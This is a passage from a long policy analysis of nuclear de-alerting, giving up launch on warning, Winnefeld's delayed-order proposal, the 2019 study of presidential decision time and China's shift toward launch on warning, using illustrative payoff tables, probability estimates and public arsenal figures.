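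Submarines pose a special problem because revealing their positions defeats their purpose. Karas describes one way around this, in which the other side names a submarine, it surfaces within a few hours, and observers fly out to confirm that it is too far away to fire at their country. The other submarines stay hidden, and the surfaced one can dive again before the observers report its position.

Critics dispute some of the times given for returning missiles to alert. Bailey and Barish think crews could reverse safety switches within hours and clear a blocked silo door with explosives, and they consider the switches practically impossible to verify. Returning missiles to alert could also take too long. Blair himself, in a passage Karas quotes, warned that reloading the whole Minuteman force would take years unless the Air Force invested in more equipment and crews.

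For missiles without warheads, inspectors could open a random sample of silos. If a fraction *f* of the missiles is secretly ready, the chance of finding at least one in *k* inspections is roughly

*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

Suppose inspectors make ten random checks on a force of 400 missiles. If 40 are secretly ready to launch, the inspectors have a 65% chance of finding one. If only four are, the chance falls to 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch large-scale cheating but miss a few missiles. Four missiles could do only limited damage to a force spread over hundreds of silos and a dozen submarines, but they might destroy most of a stockpile kept in a few depots. Blair accepts this, and would not move warheads into depots without monitoring of each weapon, the participation of China, Britain and France, and storage that could withstand a small nuclear attack.

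Karas could assume that inspectors would borrow the procedures already in use under START. That assumption no longer holds. NTI, a group that works on nuclear risks, points out that New START's verification rules, information exchanges and standing channel for raising complaints ended with the treaty.

### The re-alerting race

In a crisis, each side may hurry to restore its weapons to readiness because it fears the other will finish first. Suppose countries A and B have both de-alerted and now face each other in a crisis. Each can wait or re-alert. The numbers below are illustrative. A's result is listed first, and lower numbers are worse.

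| | B waits | B re-alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −20, −2 |
| **A re-alerts** | −2, −20 | −5, −5 |

If neither country re-alerts, nothing gets worse. If both do, they are back on high alert in the middle of a crisis. If only one does, it suffers slightly from the tension it raises, but the other country faces the worst outcome of all, because its weapons are open to attack and it cannot respond in time.

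Neither country wants a race here. If A were sure that B would wait, A would wait too. But if A expects B to re-alert, it does better to re-alert as well, so a race can start between two governments that would both prefer to avoid one. Let *p* be the chance, in A's judgment, that B re-alerts. Let *c* be the cost of re-alerting alone, *r* the cost when both do it, and *L* the loss from being caught waiting. A does better to re-alert when

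*p > c / (c + L − r)*

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 2/17, or about 12%, so a fairly small suspicion is enough to reach it. Each side's preparations also increase the other's suspicion.

Suppose that A has enough submarines at sea to retaliate whatever B does to the rest of its forces. A then loses much less if it waits while B re-alerts, perhaps 3 instead of 20. That is less than it would lose in a race, so A does better to wait whether or not B re-alerts, and the same holds for B if it has a similar force. If the loss is 8, the submarines still make waiting less risky, but A re-alerts once it puts the chance that B will re-alert above 40%.

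The table assumes that neither side wants to attack. If B saw an advantage in getting ready first, its −2 might become +2, and it would re-alert even if it were certain that A would wait. Surviving submarines also reduce this incentive, because they take away most of what B could gain.

Speed and visibility also affect *L*. A country that notices the other's preparations early and can match them quickly loses little by going second. This is why Karas wants re-alerting to take both sides about the same time. Designers also have to weigh a longer delay against a larger *L*. Disabling a missile's components delays launch by only hours or days, but a country that sees the other side repairing its missiles can repair its own in time. Storing warheads in depots adds weeks, during which a head start can grow into a decisive lead.

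Blair's answer is for each side to keep a reserve of about 500 warheads, stored next to their missiles. On the American side, 225 silos would hold Minuteman warheads and another 225 would hold the missiles. Eleven submarines would carry missiles and warheads in separate tubes, and bomber bases would store 143 more weapons. At two warheads per silo, Russia would have to use 450 of its 500 warheads to disable the Minuteman part alone, and it would first have to put them back on missiles without anyone noticing. Blair also argues that his plan compares favourably with today's forces, because a serious crisis would already set off a "break-neck" rush to higher alert.

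The main disagreement is over how large a surviving force has to be. Blair thinks a few hundred warheads able to reach Russia would deter it as well as a few thousand, so losing the rest would hardly matter. Planners who also want to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons, to limit the damage from its next attack, need many more warheads and need them quickly. For them, *L* stays high even if every submarine is safe. I think Blair is right about deterring a deliberate attack on the United States, but I am much less sure whether a few hundred slow warheads would reassure allies or deter a limited strike in a regional war.

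### The critics' case and the replies

Many critics think de-alerting addresses a problem that does not exist. The EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009), a report on a meeting of American and Russian experts, records this as the principal objection. Bailey and Barish argue that nobody could launch an American or Russian weapon by accident, because a launch requires codes and several people. They also mention the view that Russia's response to the Norwegian rocket in 1995 showed the system working. But codes guard against accidents and rogue officers, not against a president who gives a valid order because of a false warning, which is the case where extra time matters.

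Bailey and Barish also cite a Russian general who told an American audience in August 1997 that his country did not rely mainly on launch on warning. Karas quotes an interview from two months earlier in which Igor Sergeyev, about to become defence minister, said Russian missiles could be launched within tens of seconds, while an attacker's were still in flight. It seems safest to assume that Russia at least wanted the option of launching on warning.

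Ford's objection that alert status gets too much attention is harder to dismiss, because better sensors and tougher command posts could give leaders more time even if the missiles stayed on alert. Karas takes a position close to Ford's. He examined each de-alerting measure for visibility, cost, survivability and equal timing, found none that clearly passed, and suggested that the two countries cooperate on early warning instead. He thought the measures could still be useful for weapons about to be scrapped, because nobody would need to re-alert them. The Minuteman II missiles taken off alert in 1991 were in this category.

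The most serious objection to de-alerting is that it invites an attack. Bailey and Barish argue that weapons that can neither escape nor fire make better targets, and that an aggressor could strike them with weapons it had hidden or re-alerted more quickly. Karas notes that Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's head of policy, warned in 1997 of a race to re-alert. The Obama administration gave much the same reason in its 2010 review of nuclear policy for keeping nearly all silo missiles on alert, saying that an adversary might attack before the United States had finished re-alerting.

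Advocates reply that they would leave a survivable core untouched. Blair rejects any unilateral step that would make American forces less able to survive, and a submarine that needs a day to prepare its missiles is as hard to find as one that can fire at once. British submarines already patrol at reduced readiness. The loss from taking land-based missiles off alert may also be smaller than it seems. In the 1990s the United States kept 550 missiles in silos that faced at least three times as many warheads able to destroy them, and Karas infers that it had decided to accept this vulnerability.

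The reply is weaker on command and control. Bailey and Barish point out that the American system supports forces on alert, and that an attack might disable the leadership before slower submarines could receive and carry out an order. Delayed retaliation is credible only if the people and communication links needed to order it survive the delay. Karas observes that armed forces have usually preferred to spend money on weapons rather than on better command posts and communications.

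The same measures would weaken Russia's forces more than America's. In the late 1990s Russia had only one or two missile submarines at sea and relied on others that could fire from port. Taking the warheads off submarines in port would have removed most of Russia's submarine missiles from use without affecting American patrols. Vladimir Belous, a Russian analyst quoted by Karas, thought the submarines would then be easy targets even for conventional weapons. The numbers are old, but any agreement that sets the same terms for both sides can still affect them unequally.

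Some critics expect leaders to hesitate rather than race to re-alert. Bailey and Barish think that an American president might not dare to re-alert in a crisis for fear of provoking the other side, and they quote Senator Bob Smith, who concluded that de-alerting amounts to permanent disarmament. The payoff table allows for both hesitation and a race. Governments race when each expects the other to start, and a government that hesitates alone gets the worst result. The advocates again depend on the surviving core, this time to limit the harm from hesitating so that a president can safely do it.

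A more practical worry is that crews would lose proficiency. A de-alerted force deters only if its crews can return it to alert, which takes practice. Bailey and Barish doubt that peacetime budgets would pay for that practice. They expect that submarine crews who rarely went to full alert would make more mistakes when they had to, and they worry that hurried crews would take shortcuts on safety. Another problem with drills is that they look like actual re-alerting to outside observers.

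The usual answer is phased or tiered alert, in which part of the force stays ready, crews rotate through it, and the rest comes off alert a portion at a time while each side watches the other. This would probably preserve the skills. The closest thing to a test is the bomber force, which came off round-the-clock alert 35 years ago, but its record is weak evidence either way. *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Air Force began trying to make more of these bombers fit to fly by speeding up spare parts and maintenance. But the B-52 has been in service for 64 years, according to a Senate statement by Davis on behalf of Global Strike Command, and old age explains the need for the campaign at least as well as a relaxed routine does.

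Opinions also differ on theft and accidents. Bailey and Barish say that a warhead is easier to steal once it is off its missile, and that missiles, like light bulbs, may fail when switched back on. Blair thinks that the present routine is riskier because it keeps warheads moving between bases and workshops, and that they are safest in locked storage. Both could be right about different measures. Warheads in a guarded depot are probably safer from thieves than warheads that crews drive around to make them hard to target. Karas also considers this mobile option and finds it expensive and risky.

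Verification could fail in a crisis, when it is most needed. Bailey and Barish expect that a government would then treat foreign inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their access, which the other side would take as a bad sign. Karas suggests remote sensors on silo doors, which would reduce the need for inspectors to visit, but a government could switch those off too. Advocates of de-alerting can reply that some cheating is tolerable when the core is safe. Bailey and Barish's other objection, that de-alerting would bypass the START negotiations, no longer applies because there is now no treaty or negotiation.

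### How much time is left in a crisis

De-alerting removes the president's option to launch silo missiles before they are hit, rather than giving more time to use it. The president can then retaliate only with what survives, and the deadline for doing so depends on how long the submarines and command links last. Tiered alert, which addresses the concern about proficiency well, therefore adds little decision time. If 100 of the 400 silo missiles stay on alert, the president has less to lose by waiting, but must still decide within about seven minutes whether to launch those 100.

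Taking all bombers and missiles off alert has a large benefit in peacetime. A delay of a few hours is enough to outlast a false alarm about missiles from Russia. A day would give advisers time to meet properly, question the sensor crews and check an AI adviser's analysis. There is no reason to prefer a delay of weeks to one of hours if the only aim is to guard against false alarms.

Making re-alerting take weeks helps because governments may re-alert in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous. Suppose one month in ten years is a crisis month, and a false alarm in that month is 100 times as likely to lead to a launch as one in an ordinary month. The crisis month then accounts for 100/219, or 46%, of the decade's risk. If crews undo the de-alerting on the first day of the crisis, it prevents only the other 54%. If undoing it takes longer than the crisis lasts, it prevents nearly all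 of the risk. The factor of 100 is a guess. With a factor of 10, the crisis month accounts for 8% of the risk, and with a factor of 1,000, 89%.

In a confrontation as long as the 13-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962, safety switches could have been back in the launch position by the second day. Remounting warheads stored beside their missiles would have taken days to weeks, so much of the force might have remained unable to launch quickly throughout the crisis. Storing warheads in depots would have kept nearly the whole force from launching quickly, but of the three measures it would also have carried the greatest danger from a few hidden weapons.

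Even a race to re-alert leaves some time to decide, because re-alerting is not immediate. Karas compares the two countries to gunslingers who have left their guns with the barkeeper and must fetch them before they can fight, which gives them a chance to consider whether the quarrel is worth it. He also warns that if nuclear war seems further off, a conventional war may look safer, or one side may try to seize what it wants before the other's weapons are ready.

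De-alerting silo missiles would help little in the regional war that Chambers and colleagues consider most likely, and it could even hurt if the president wanted to respond quickly with a weapon that was in storage.

Of the measures proposed so far, removing warheads from their missiles and storing them nearby looks the most useful for a crisis. This arrangement could outlast a short crisis, and it does not concentrate the warheads at a few sites that an enemy could target. But it would require American and Russian inspectors to monitor each other's warheads, and the two countries have had no agreed way to count even the missiles since New START expired.

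## Giving up launch on warning in the United States

A president could avoid having to decide within seven minutes whether to launch, without moving any warheads. Crews would stay on duty and missiles would stay ready to fire, but the government would decide in advance not to launch them in response to a sensor report. The United States would ride out an attack and retaliate mostly from submarines. This policy would require no inspections, which matters now that New START's inspections have ended.

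According to Chambers and colleagues, several American administrations have kept the ability to launch on warning but decided not to rely on it for deterrence. Those administrations also shaped their forces and retaliation plans so that a president would, in most circumstances, have little reason to fire silo missiles early. Giving up launch on warning would go further than this existing policy by removing the option.

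### New orders for the same missiles

The change could take the form of a policy, a procedure or a declaration. A policy might be a classified instruction to planners to drop every option that requires launching American missiles before enemy missiles arrive. A procedure might limit the head of Strategic Command, on the emergency call, to briefing the president on retaliation after an attack, or it might require crews to refuse a launch order until sensors had detected a nuclear explosion. A declaration would make the decision public, so Moscow and Beijing would also learn of it.

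A policy is the weakest of these options because it binds planners but leaves the president free to order a launch anyway. A procedure that crews cannot bypass in a few minutes would bind the president too, even when an early launch was the right choice. The government could keep the change secret to preserve some uncertainty, but Chambers and colleagues see a significant risk that adversaries would find out.

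No foreign government could verify that the United States had given up launch on warning. The policy would still have its main benefit, which is to keep an American president from starting a war over a false warning from a faulty chip. Reassuring Russia is secondary. Russian disbelief would even help deterrence a little, because Russian planners would have to allow for the possibility that the United States might still launch on warning.

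Leaving the missiles ready also avoids two of the main problems with de-alerting: a race to re-alert in a crisis and the decline of crews' skills. A president could probably make the change without Congress, because the ban on making silo missiles less ready seems to cover the missiles rather than the war plans, although opponents could argue over the word "responsiveness". But the change would be as easy to reverse as to make. The next president could restore launch on warning in an afternoon, and a frightened president could try to do so during an alarm.

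Giving up launch on warning gives the president considerably more time, but only when missiles appear to be heading for the silos. Instead of choosing by minute 17 on Blair's timeline, the president can wait until about minute 30 to see whether warheads land. A false alarm would cause only a tense half hour. After a real attack, the next deadline could be hours or days away. Staff could use that time to check an AI system's proposed response against reports of where warheads had fallen, though the reports would be patchy. In a regional war with no missiles heading for the silos, the change adds no time.

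### An order that takes effect hours later

The obvious weakness of riding out an attack is that the president may not survive it. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes a way around this called "decide under attack". Winnefeld is a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. After watching many exercises, he thinks a president would very probably still be unsure whether the attack was real when they had to decide.

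Under his plan, the president would give an order while the sensors still showed missiles in flight, but the strike would begin a few hours later. Submarines, any bombers that had taken off, and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out. The president would cancel the strike if no warheads landed. If warheads killed the president, the strike would go ahead without a further decision. A president who survived a real attack could change the response in light of what had happened, provided the command system still worked.

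Winnefeld wants to prevent two disasters. In one, the president doubts a real attack and never responds. In the other, the president believes a false alarm and launches missiles that nobody can call back. Both are more likely if the president can only fire at once or do nothing. A delayed order gives an unsure president a third option.

The plan also gives the president more time for the first decision. The order only has to go out before the first warheads land, at minute 27 on Blair's timeline. If sending it takes three minutes, the president can deliberate from minute 10 to minute 24, which is 14 minutes instead of 7. If a submarine near the coast fired a missile that landed at minute 15, the president would have two minutes, where an immediate silo launch might leave none. The president could then use the hours before the strike begins to find out whether to cancel it.

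A delayed strike requires less to survive than riding out the attack does, because the strike could go ahead even if the president, Washington and the silos were gone. But the order must go out before the warheads arrive, the submarines must survive for a few hours, and their crews must be able to receive a cancellation. Few bombers would take part after a surprise attack because none are on alert on an ordinary day.

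The cancellation is needed only if the alarm was false, and in that case no warheads have damaged the system that has to send it. Winnefeld concedes that this could go wrong if a false warning and a launch order coincided with the loss of the whole command system in peacetime, or with the president's sudden incapacity and no successor at hand. He considers the odds minuscule.

That estimate seems too optimistic, because the cancellation has to reach every submarine. If five submarines have the order and each has an independent 1% chance of missing the cancellation, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. A delayed order would also be easier to give than an immediate one. Suppose that a president facing an unresolved false alarm would launch immediately 1% of the time but, if offered the delay, would order a delayed strike 50% of the time. Offering the delay would then raise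 the chance of a mistaken attack from 1% to about 2.5%. If each submarine had only a 0.1% chance of missing the cancellation, offering the delay would instead lower the chance of a mistaken attack to 0.25%. The delay reduces the risk only if each submarine's chance of missing the cancellation is below about 0.4%.

These percentages are guesses. With hours to repeat the message, command posts could probably meet the stricter standard in peacetime, but meeting it in war would be harder. Chambers and colleagues expect that in most plausible cases a president would consider nuclear strikes well into a conventional conflict, after an adversary had begun attacking the command system. A false alarm is more believable then, and a cancellation is less likely to get through. The Navy could reverse the default, so that submarines held their fire unless a second message confirmed the order, but then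 an enemy could stop the retaliation by killing the president, the outcome Winnefeld set out to prevent.

Winnefeld answers two other objections. One is that bombers already offer a delayed response, since their crews can turn back. He replies that bombers make up a small part of the force and are rarely on alert. The other is that the plan makes silo missiles unnecessary. He would keep them as a backup in case the other weapons had a technical fault, and for an immediate launch if the president was certain of the attack. His proposal therefore leaves launch on warning in place. A government that gave up launch on warning could still adopt the delayed order, and would have more use for it.

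### What would be left without the silo missiles

Riding out an attack is a reasonable plan only if enough weapons survive to retaliate. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States deploys about 1,670 warheads for long-range use, with 400 on silo missiles, 970 on submarines and 300 at bomber bases. About 100 more bombs are in Europe for shorter-range aircraft. Eight to ten submarines are usually at sea, carrying an average of about 90 warheads each, a figure the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also gives. Four or five of these submarines are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, and the others could reach full alert in hours or days.

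| What the United States loses | Warheads left if silo missiles ride out the attack | Warheads available if all 400 launch first |
|---|---|---|
| Silos only | 1,270 | 1,670 |
| Silos, bomber bases and submarines in port | 720–900 | 1,120–1,300 |
| Everything except the submarines on hard alert | 360–450 | 760–850 |

The table assumes that an attack on the silos destroys every missile in them, which is slightly pessimistic. If each attacking warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its silo and Russia fires two at each silo, 4% of the missiles survive, or 16 of the 400.

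Without the silo missiles, the United States would lose about a quarter of these warheads. If a surprise attack also destroyed the bombers and the submarines in port, at least 720 would remain. Even in the last row, 360 remain, nearly all of them with a yield of 90 kilotons or more, about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. If a fifth of those failed, 288 would still reach their targets, close to the few hundred that Blair considers enough to deter Russia. But launching the silo missiles promptly would roughly double the force in that row, so they matter to a planner preparing for the worst case.

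The result depends almost entirely on submarines staying hidden. If Russia could sink four of the eight at once, the second row would fall from 720 to 360. Chambers and colleagues think Russia would have to get dramatically better at tracking submarines before it could destroy a large part of the American force.

An attack on the silos would also use up much of Russia's own land-based missile force. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 1,092 warheads for Russia's 327 land-based long-range missiles. Firing two warheads at each of the 400 loaded silos would use 800 of them, or 73%. Also targeting the 45 launch control centres and the 50 silos that the Air Force keeps empty but usable would raise the total to 990, or 91%. Russia would still have about 930 warheads for its submarines. The attack would use a smaller share of its force if Russia loaded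 more warheads onto its missiles. Now that New START has expired, Russia could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

Supporters of silo missiles often point to the number of warheads needed to destroy them. Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues that destroying each hardened silo would take several high-yield warheads, so an enemy could not disarm the United States without an enormous attack. This is a sound reason to have silo missiles but not to launch them on warning, because the attacker would have to use the 800 warheads whether or not the president would have launched before they arrived.

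### What prompt launch adds

Chambers and colleagues think the ability to launch promptly also deters Russia by creating doubt. Russian planners cannot be sure that their warheads will find missiles in the silos. Let *S* be the number of American warheads that survive elsewhere, and *q* the chance, in Russian eyes, that the president launches the silo missiles in time. Ignoring the few missiles that survive in their silos, the expected retaliation is

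*S + 400q*

Suppose *q* is 30% today and would fall to 10% after a public declaration. It would not fall to zero because the missiles would still be ready to launch. With 720 warheads surviving at sea, the expected retaliation drops from 840 warheads to 760, or by about 10%. With only 360 surviving, it drops from 480 to 400, or by 17%. Russia could also expect an attack to destroy 360 silo missiles instead of 280. Still, it is hard to imagine a Russian leader being deterred by 840 warheads but not by 760.

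The stronger version of the argument, from the first section, is that Russian leaders may fear a hurried American reply they could not control. But this threat works only to the extent that a president really might launch in a hurry, and the same readiness makes a false alarm dangerous. A procedure that makes a mistaken launch less likely will also weaken the threat.

Whether the exchange is worth it depends on two small probabilities. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a deliberate mass attack and *e* the yearly chance that the United States launches on a false alarm. Giving up launch on warning removes *e* but may raise *a* by some fraction *d*. If the two wars would be equally bad, the change reduces the total risk when

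*e > a × d*

If *a* and *e* are both 0.1% a year, the illustrative values from the earlier discussion of false alarms, a deliberate attack would have to become twice as likely before giving up launch on warning did more harm than good. If *e* is only 0.01%, a 10% rise in the likelihood of attack would be enough. Much of the dispute over launch on warning is about the size of *e*, and the historical record is too short to settle it.

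Prompt launch also protects against losing the command links, because a president who expects to lose contact with the submarines can send orders while it is still possible. If there is a 50% chance that someone with authority can reach the submarines after the attack, the expected retaliation from the 720 warheads at sea is 360 warheads. Improving the links to raise that chance to 90% increases the expected retaliation to 648. That adds 288 warheads, while a 30% chance of launching the silo missiles in time adds 120. An early launch order would also reach the submarines, but Winnefeld's delayed order would give the same protection because it is also sent early, and it does not require any missile to leave early.

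### The study Congress ordered

Congress asked for a study of presidential decision time in its defence act for fiscal 2019. The House of Representatives first wanted the study to assess the benefits and risks of reducing the role of launch under attack. The Senate did not agree to that wording, and the compromise asked more generally how to give the president longer to decide. In December 2018 the Pentagon asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, to do the study. Chambers and colleagues completed their unclassified report, which is supported by a classified annex, in June 2019.

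The team began with official documents and earlier research, then conducted 33 interviews. The interviewees included retired heads of Strategic Command and current and former officials from the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department. The team used this material to draw up ideas for relieving time pressure, and judged each idea by how much pressure it would relieve, how it would affect other policy goals, and whether it was affordable and feasible. Experts refined the ideas in a workshop, and participants in two table-top exercises talked through a plausible scenario to explore how much each idea would help.

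Chambers and colleagues found four ways to relieve the pressure. The government can provide more time to gather information and deliberate, help people use the available time better, reduce the need to decide quickly, or remove the option of deciding quickly. Most of their proposals fall under the first three.

| Proposal | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for signs that an adversary is preparing to use nuclear weapons | Planning and consultation start before any launch | Analysts may misread the signs |
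| Improve missile-warning sensors | Adds seconds or minutes | Missile flight time sets the limit |
| Assess a regional nuclear strike faster | Leaders learn sooner what the adversary did and why | The information comes from many places |
| Write a crisis handbook covering each nuclear adversary | Officials know their roles and what information they need | Officials have to write it and keep it current |
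| Hold regular exercises for senior advisers | Advisers do not have to learn the procedure mid-crisis | Busy officials may not attend, and a poor performance may leak |
| Strengthen command links | The president worries less about losing contact with the forces | Different kinds of war call for different systems |
| Build a mobile land-based missile | More of the force can survive an attack | Cost, disruption and political resistance |
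| Develop fast non-nuclear weapons | The president can hit some targets without going nuclear | Adversaries may build more nuclear weapons in response |

The proposal on exercises is modest and seems useful. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to advise a president in a nuclear crisis had barely encountered the process. They suggest that a former elected official or a close confidant could stand in if the president has no time for exercises, so that staff at least practise explaining the options to a politician. They also found that the government watched for signs of nuclear preparations much less closely than it had in the Cold War.

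They describe three circumstances for prompt use of nuclear weapons: a regional nuclear war, a strike on an adversary's weapons before it can fire them, and a massive attack on American silos or command links. They rate the massive attack the most dangerous and the least likely, and call that case "employ before destruction" to avoid the confusion around "launch on warning". If an enemy attacked only some of the silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain and the president would have little reason to hurry.

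A hurried president might misread the situation and order a strike that was unjustified or far too large, or might fail to act when a prompt strike would have prevented further attacks. The team considers a mass launch when there is no attack extremely unlikely. It worries more that, in the confusion of a real war, a president might order a limited strike that killed more people than intended and provoked a larger reply.

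Its main recommendations are to prepare advisers better, make forces and command links harder to destroy, and improve both early warning and the assessment of attacks after they land. It opposes ending prompt launch, saying that this would carry "inordinate risk in the current strategic setting". It cites a bipartisan commission led by former defence secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger, which also rejected de-alerting in 2009 but wanted the American and Russian presidents to have more time and information before retaliating.

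### Where the study's case is weak

Only about four of the report's 48 pages deal with ending prompt launch, the subject closest to the House's original question. Chambers and colleagues say two risks outweigh the benefits: a re-alerting race and crews losing their skills. Both risks come from altering the missiles, so they would not arise from a policy, procedure or declaration that left the missiles ready, although the team lists those as ways to give up prompt launch. The remaining objection to such measures is that they would reduce deterrence and allies' confidence, but the unclassified report does not estimate by how much.

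The report's account of recent trends is also hard to follow. Chambers and colleagues say that reopening the question would make sense if the risk of accidental war had grown or the world had become safer, but that the risk has fallen and the world has become more dangerous. They are convincing about the world becoming more dangerous. But they also warn that hackers might plant a false alarm, that new manoeuvring missiles could shorten warning time, and that adversaries can attack the satellites and networks a president would depend on, all of which could make accidental war more likely. Better safeguards may have offset these dangers, but the report gives no measurements to show it.

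Another argument is that Russia and China cannot be very worried about an American surprise attack, since they keep most of their mobile missiles in garrison and most of their submarines in port. But Karas thought that Russia's mobile missiles in garrison depended on launch on warning to survive such an attack. If so, Russian leaders may instead be relaxed about basing because they expect to fire quickly, which is not reassuring.

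The team acknowledges that many of its conclusions are subjective. It lists 49 people and two military offices that it consulted. Seventeen of the 49 are serving or retired generals and admirals. None of the 49 had been president, vice president or secretary of defence, although the study is about how presidents decide. The colonel named as the report's responsible contact is also on the list. Chambers and colleagues say that further research should involve more people from regional commands and intelligence agencies, and more former senior political leaders.

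The pool did include people with opposing views, though, among them Blair and Jon Wolfsthal, a critic of silo missiles, and Walter Slocombe and Franklin Miller, who had written against de-alerting. Winnefeld also took part, but the unclassified report does not assess a delayed order like the one he proposed three months later. The team promised not to attribute comments, so readers cannot tell how opinion divided on ending prompt launch, or whether the critics changed anyone's mind.

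Expert judgment is better evidence for some of the findings than for others. People who have run emergency conferences know whether advisers arrive unprepared and whether the scripts make sense to a politician, so the recommendations on training deserve a good deal of trust. But none of them has seen a Russian leader decide against an attack because the United States could launch within minutes, so their views on whether that ability deters Russia are informed guesses. Many had also spent their careers in a system built around launch on warning.

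### American policy in 2026

The most recent formal review of American nuclear policy, in 2022, reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances" and rejected a promise never to use them first. Guidance issued in 2024 required the armed forces to be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. In 2026 the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, is leading it with Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command.

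Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes the expected changes as more options for limited nuclear use and less emphasis on damage limitation, which means destroying or disabling an enemy's nuclear forces so that fewer of its weapons can hit the United States. None of the reported changes ends launch on warning, so the policy of keeping the option without relying on it appears to remain in place.

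The review could still weaken the case for prompt launch. Silo missiles are the fastest part of the American force, which makes them valuable to planners who want to destroy Russian missiles before they are launched. If that goal, known as damage limitation, matters less, a president loses less by waiting. The Association opposes damage limitation and argues that it pushes Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis, before American weapons can reach theirs. Dropping it might therefore also give Russian and Chinese leaders more time, if they believed the change was real. China has meanwhile been moving towards launch on warning.

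Colby's stated priorities match the likelihoods in the 2019 study. *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (Gulf News, 2026) reports that he considers a regional nuclear conflict a greater danger than a surprise mass strike. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, September 2026) reports his testimony that the Pentagon was increasing the president's nuclear options. Adding options for a regional war does not require silo missiles that can launch within minutes. But those options could give a president more occasions to consider using nuclear weapons, and the Association objects to them on the grounds that they raise the risk of nuclear war.

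Some supporters of a larger force oppose the review's direction, arguing that limited threats are credible only if the United States would also come out ahead in an all-out war. One senior congressional staff member told NBC News that the study was out of line with President Trump's position. If the opponents' view prevails, planners will still want silo missiles that can reach Russian or Chinese weapons quickly.

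Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. They expect the Minuteman III to stay in service until at least 2050 because its replacement, the Sentinel, is years late. The Sentinel will also sit in silos, and Kristensen and colleagues note that it would not solve the problems of launch on warning. A 2020 Air Force briefing suggested that a three-year delay could take about 85 missiles off alert. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon might respond by putting more warheads on the remaining missiles, which would increase the pressure to launch them early.

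## China's move from low alert toward launch on warning

China started with the long decision time that American advocates of de-alerting want. For decades it stored nearly all its warheads away from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed, which gave its leaders hours or days to decide. It is now building the equipment to launch within minutes, so its case helps show why a government gives up decision time it already has.

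### A small force that could wait

In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese-language sources to explain how small a nuclear force China's leaders wanted. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. In the 1980s, once the force could strike back at Soviet cities, China stopped adding to it. In 2019 China still had about 290 warheads, and the missiles meant to carry most of them lacked the range to hit the mainland United States.

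China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Its weapons were for hitting back, and they deterred an attacker who could not be sure of destroying all of them. Suppose China has *n* missiles. Each has a chance *s* of surviving an attack and, if it survives, a chance *g* of getting past missile defences. If the missiles' fates are independent, the chance that at least one lands is

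*1 − (1 − sg)ⁿ*

If China has 20 missiles, each with an independent 10% chance of surviving a first strike, and its attacker has no missile defences, the chance that at least one missile survives and gets through is 88%. Retaliating faster does not raise this chance. As long as the surviving missiles and their command links last, China loses nothing by waiting an hour or a week to retaliate.

Much of China's low-alert posture is still in place. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has about 620 warheads and keeps nearly all of them apart from their launchers, in regional storage sites and a hardened central site in the Qinling mountains. In April 2026 the Chinese government told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that its forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal times. The Central Military Commission, through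 which Xi Jinping runs the armed forces, raises that level if China comes under nuclear threat.

Analysts cited by Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages of alert. Missile bases speed up their preparations at the second and reach maximum readiness at the third. At the fourth, designated commanders gain authority to launch once they receive a formal order, which comes only at the sixth. Leaders can stop at any stage, and a false alarm outside a crisis cannot lead to the launch of a missile whose warhead is stored in a mountain. However, moving up through the stages in a crisis may look like preparation for an attack, an objection that critics of de-alerting also raise.

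### Silos, satellites and radars

Since 2020 China has been building 320 silos in three northern desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The silos are for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire quickly. The Pentagon expects the arsenal to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

The Pentagon says China intends to adopt "early warning counterstrike", a term from Chinese military writing that it treats as equivalent to launch on warning. According to passages from its latest annual report on China's military, published in December 2025 and reproduced by Andrew Erickson (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably detect the missile from thousands of kilometres away. In 2019, President Vladimir Putin named early warning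 as an area of Russian support for China, according to the Transatlantic Leadership Network (2026).

Those warning times are close to Blair's American timeline, in which warning crews report at minute 4. If China's warning also took four minutes, and sending the order and launching took five, a missile with a 30-minute flight would leave at most 21 minutes to assess the warning, reach Xi and get a decision. A submarine missile with a 15-minute flight would leave at most six. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) quotes Hans Kristensen, who expects only "a couple of minutes of deliberation" under launch on warning. Nobody outside China has published whether China has an emergency conference, or how long it would take.

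Chinese units have practised something similar. In a November 2021 exercise, officers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered a launch on the spot. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the missiles were nuclear or conventional, so the exercise may have had nothing to do with nuclear warning.

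### What is documented and what is inferred

The evidence is strongest for the silos, because anyone can buy satellite images of them, and weakest for the launch policy itself.

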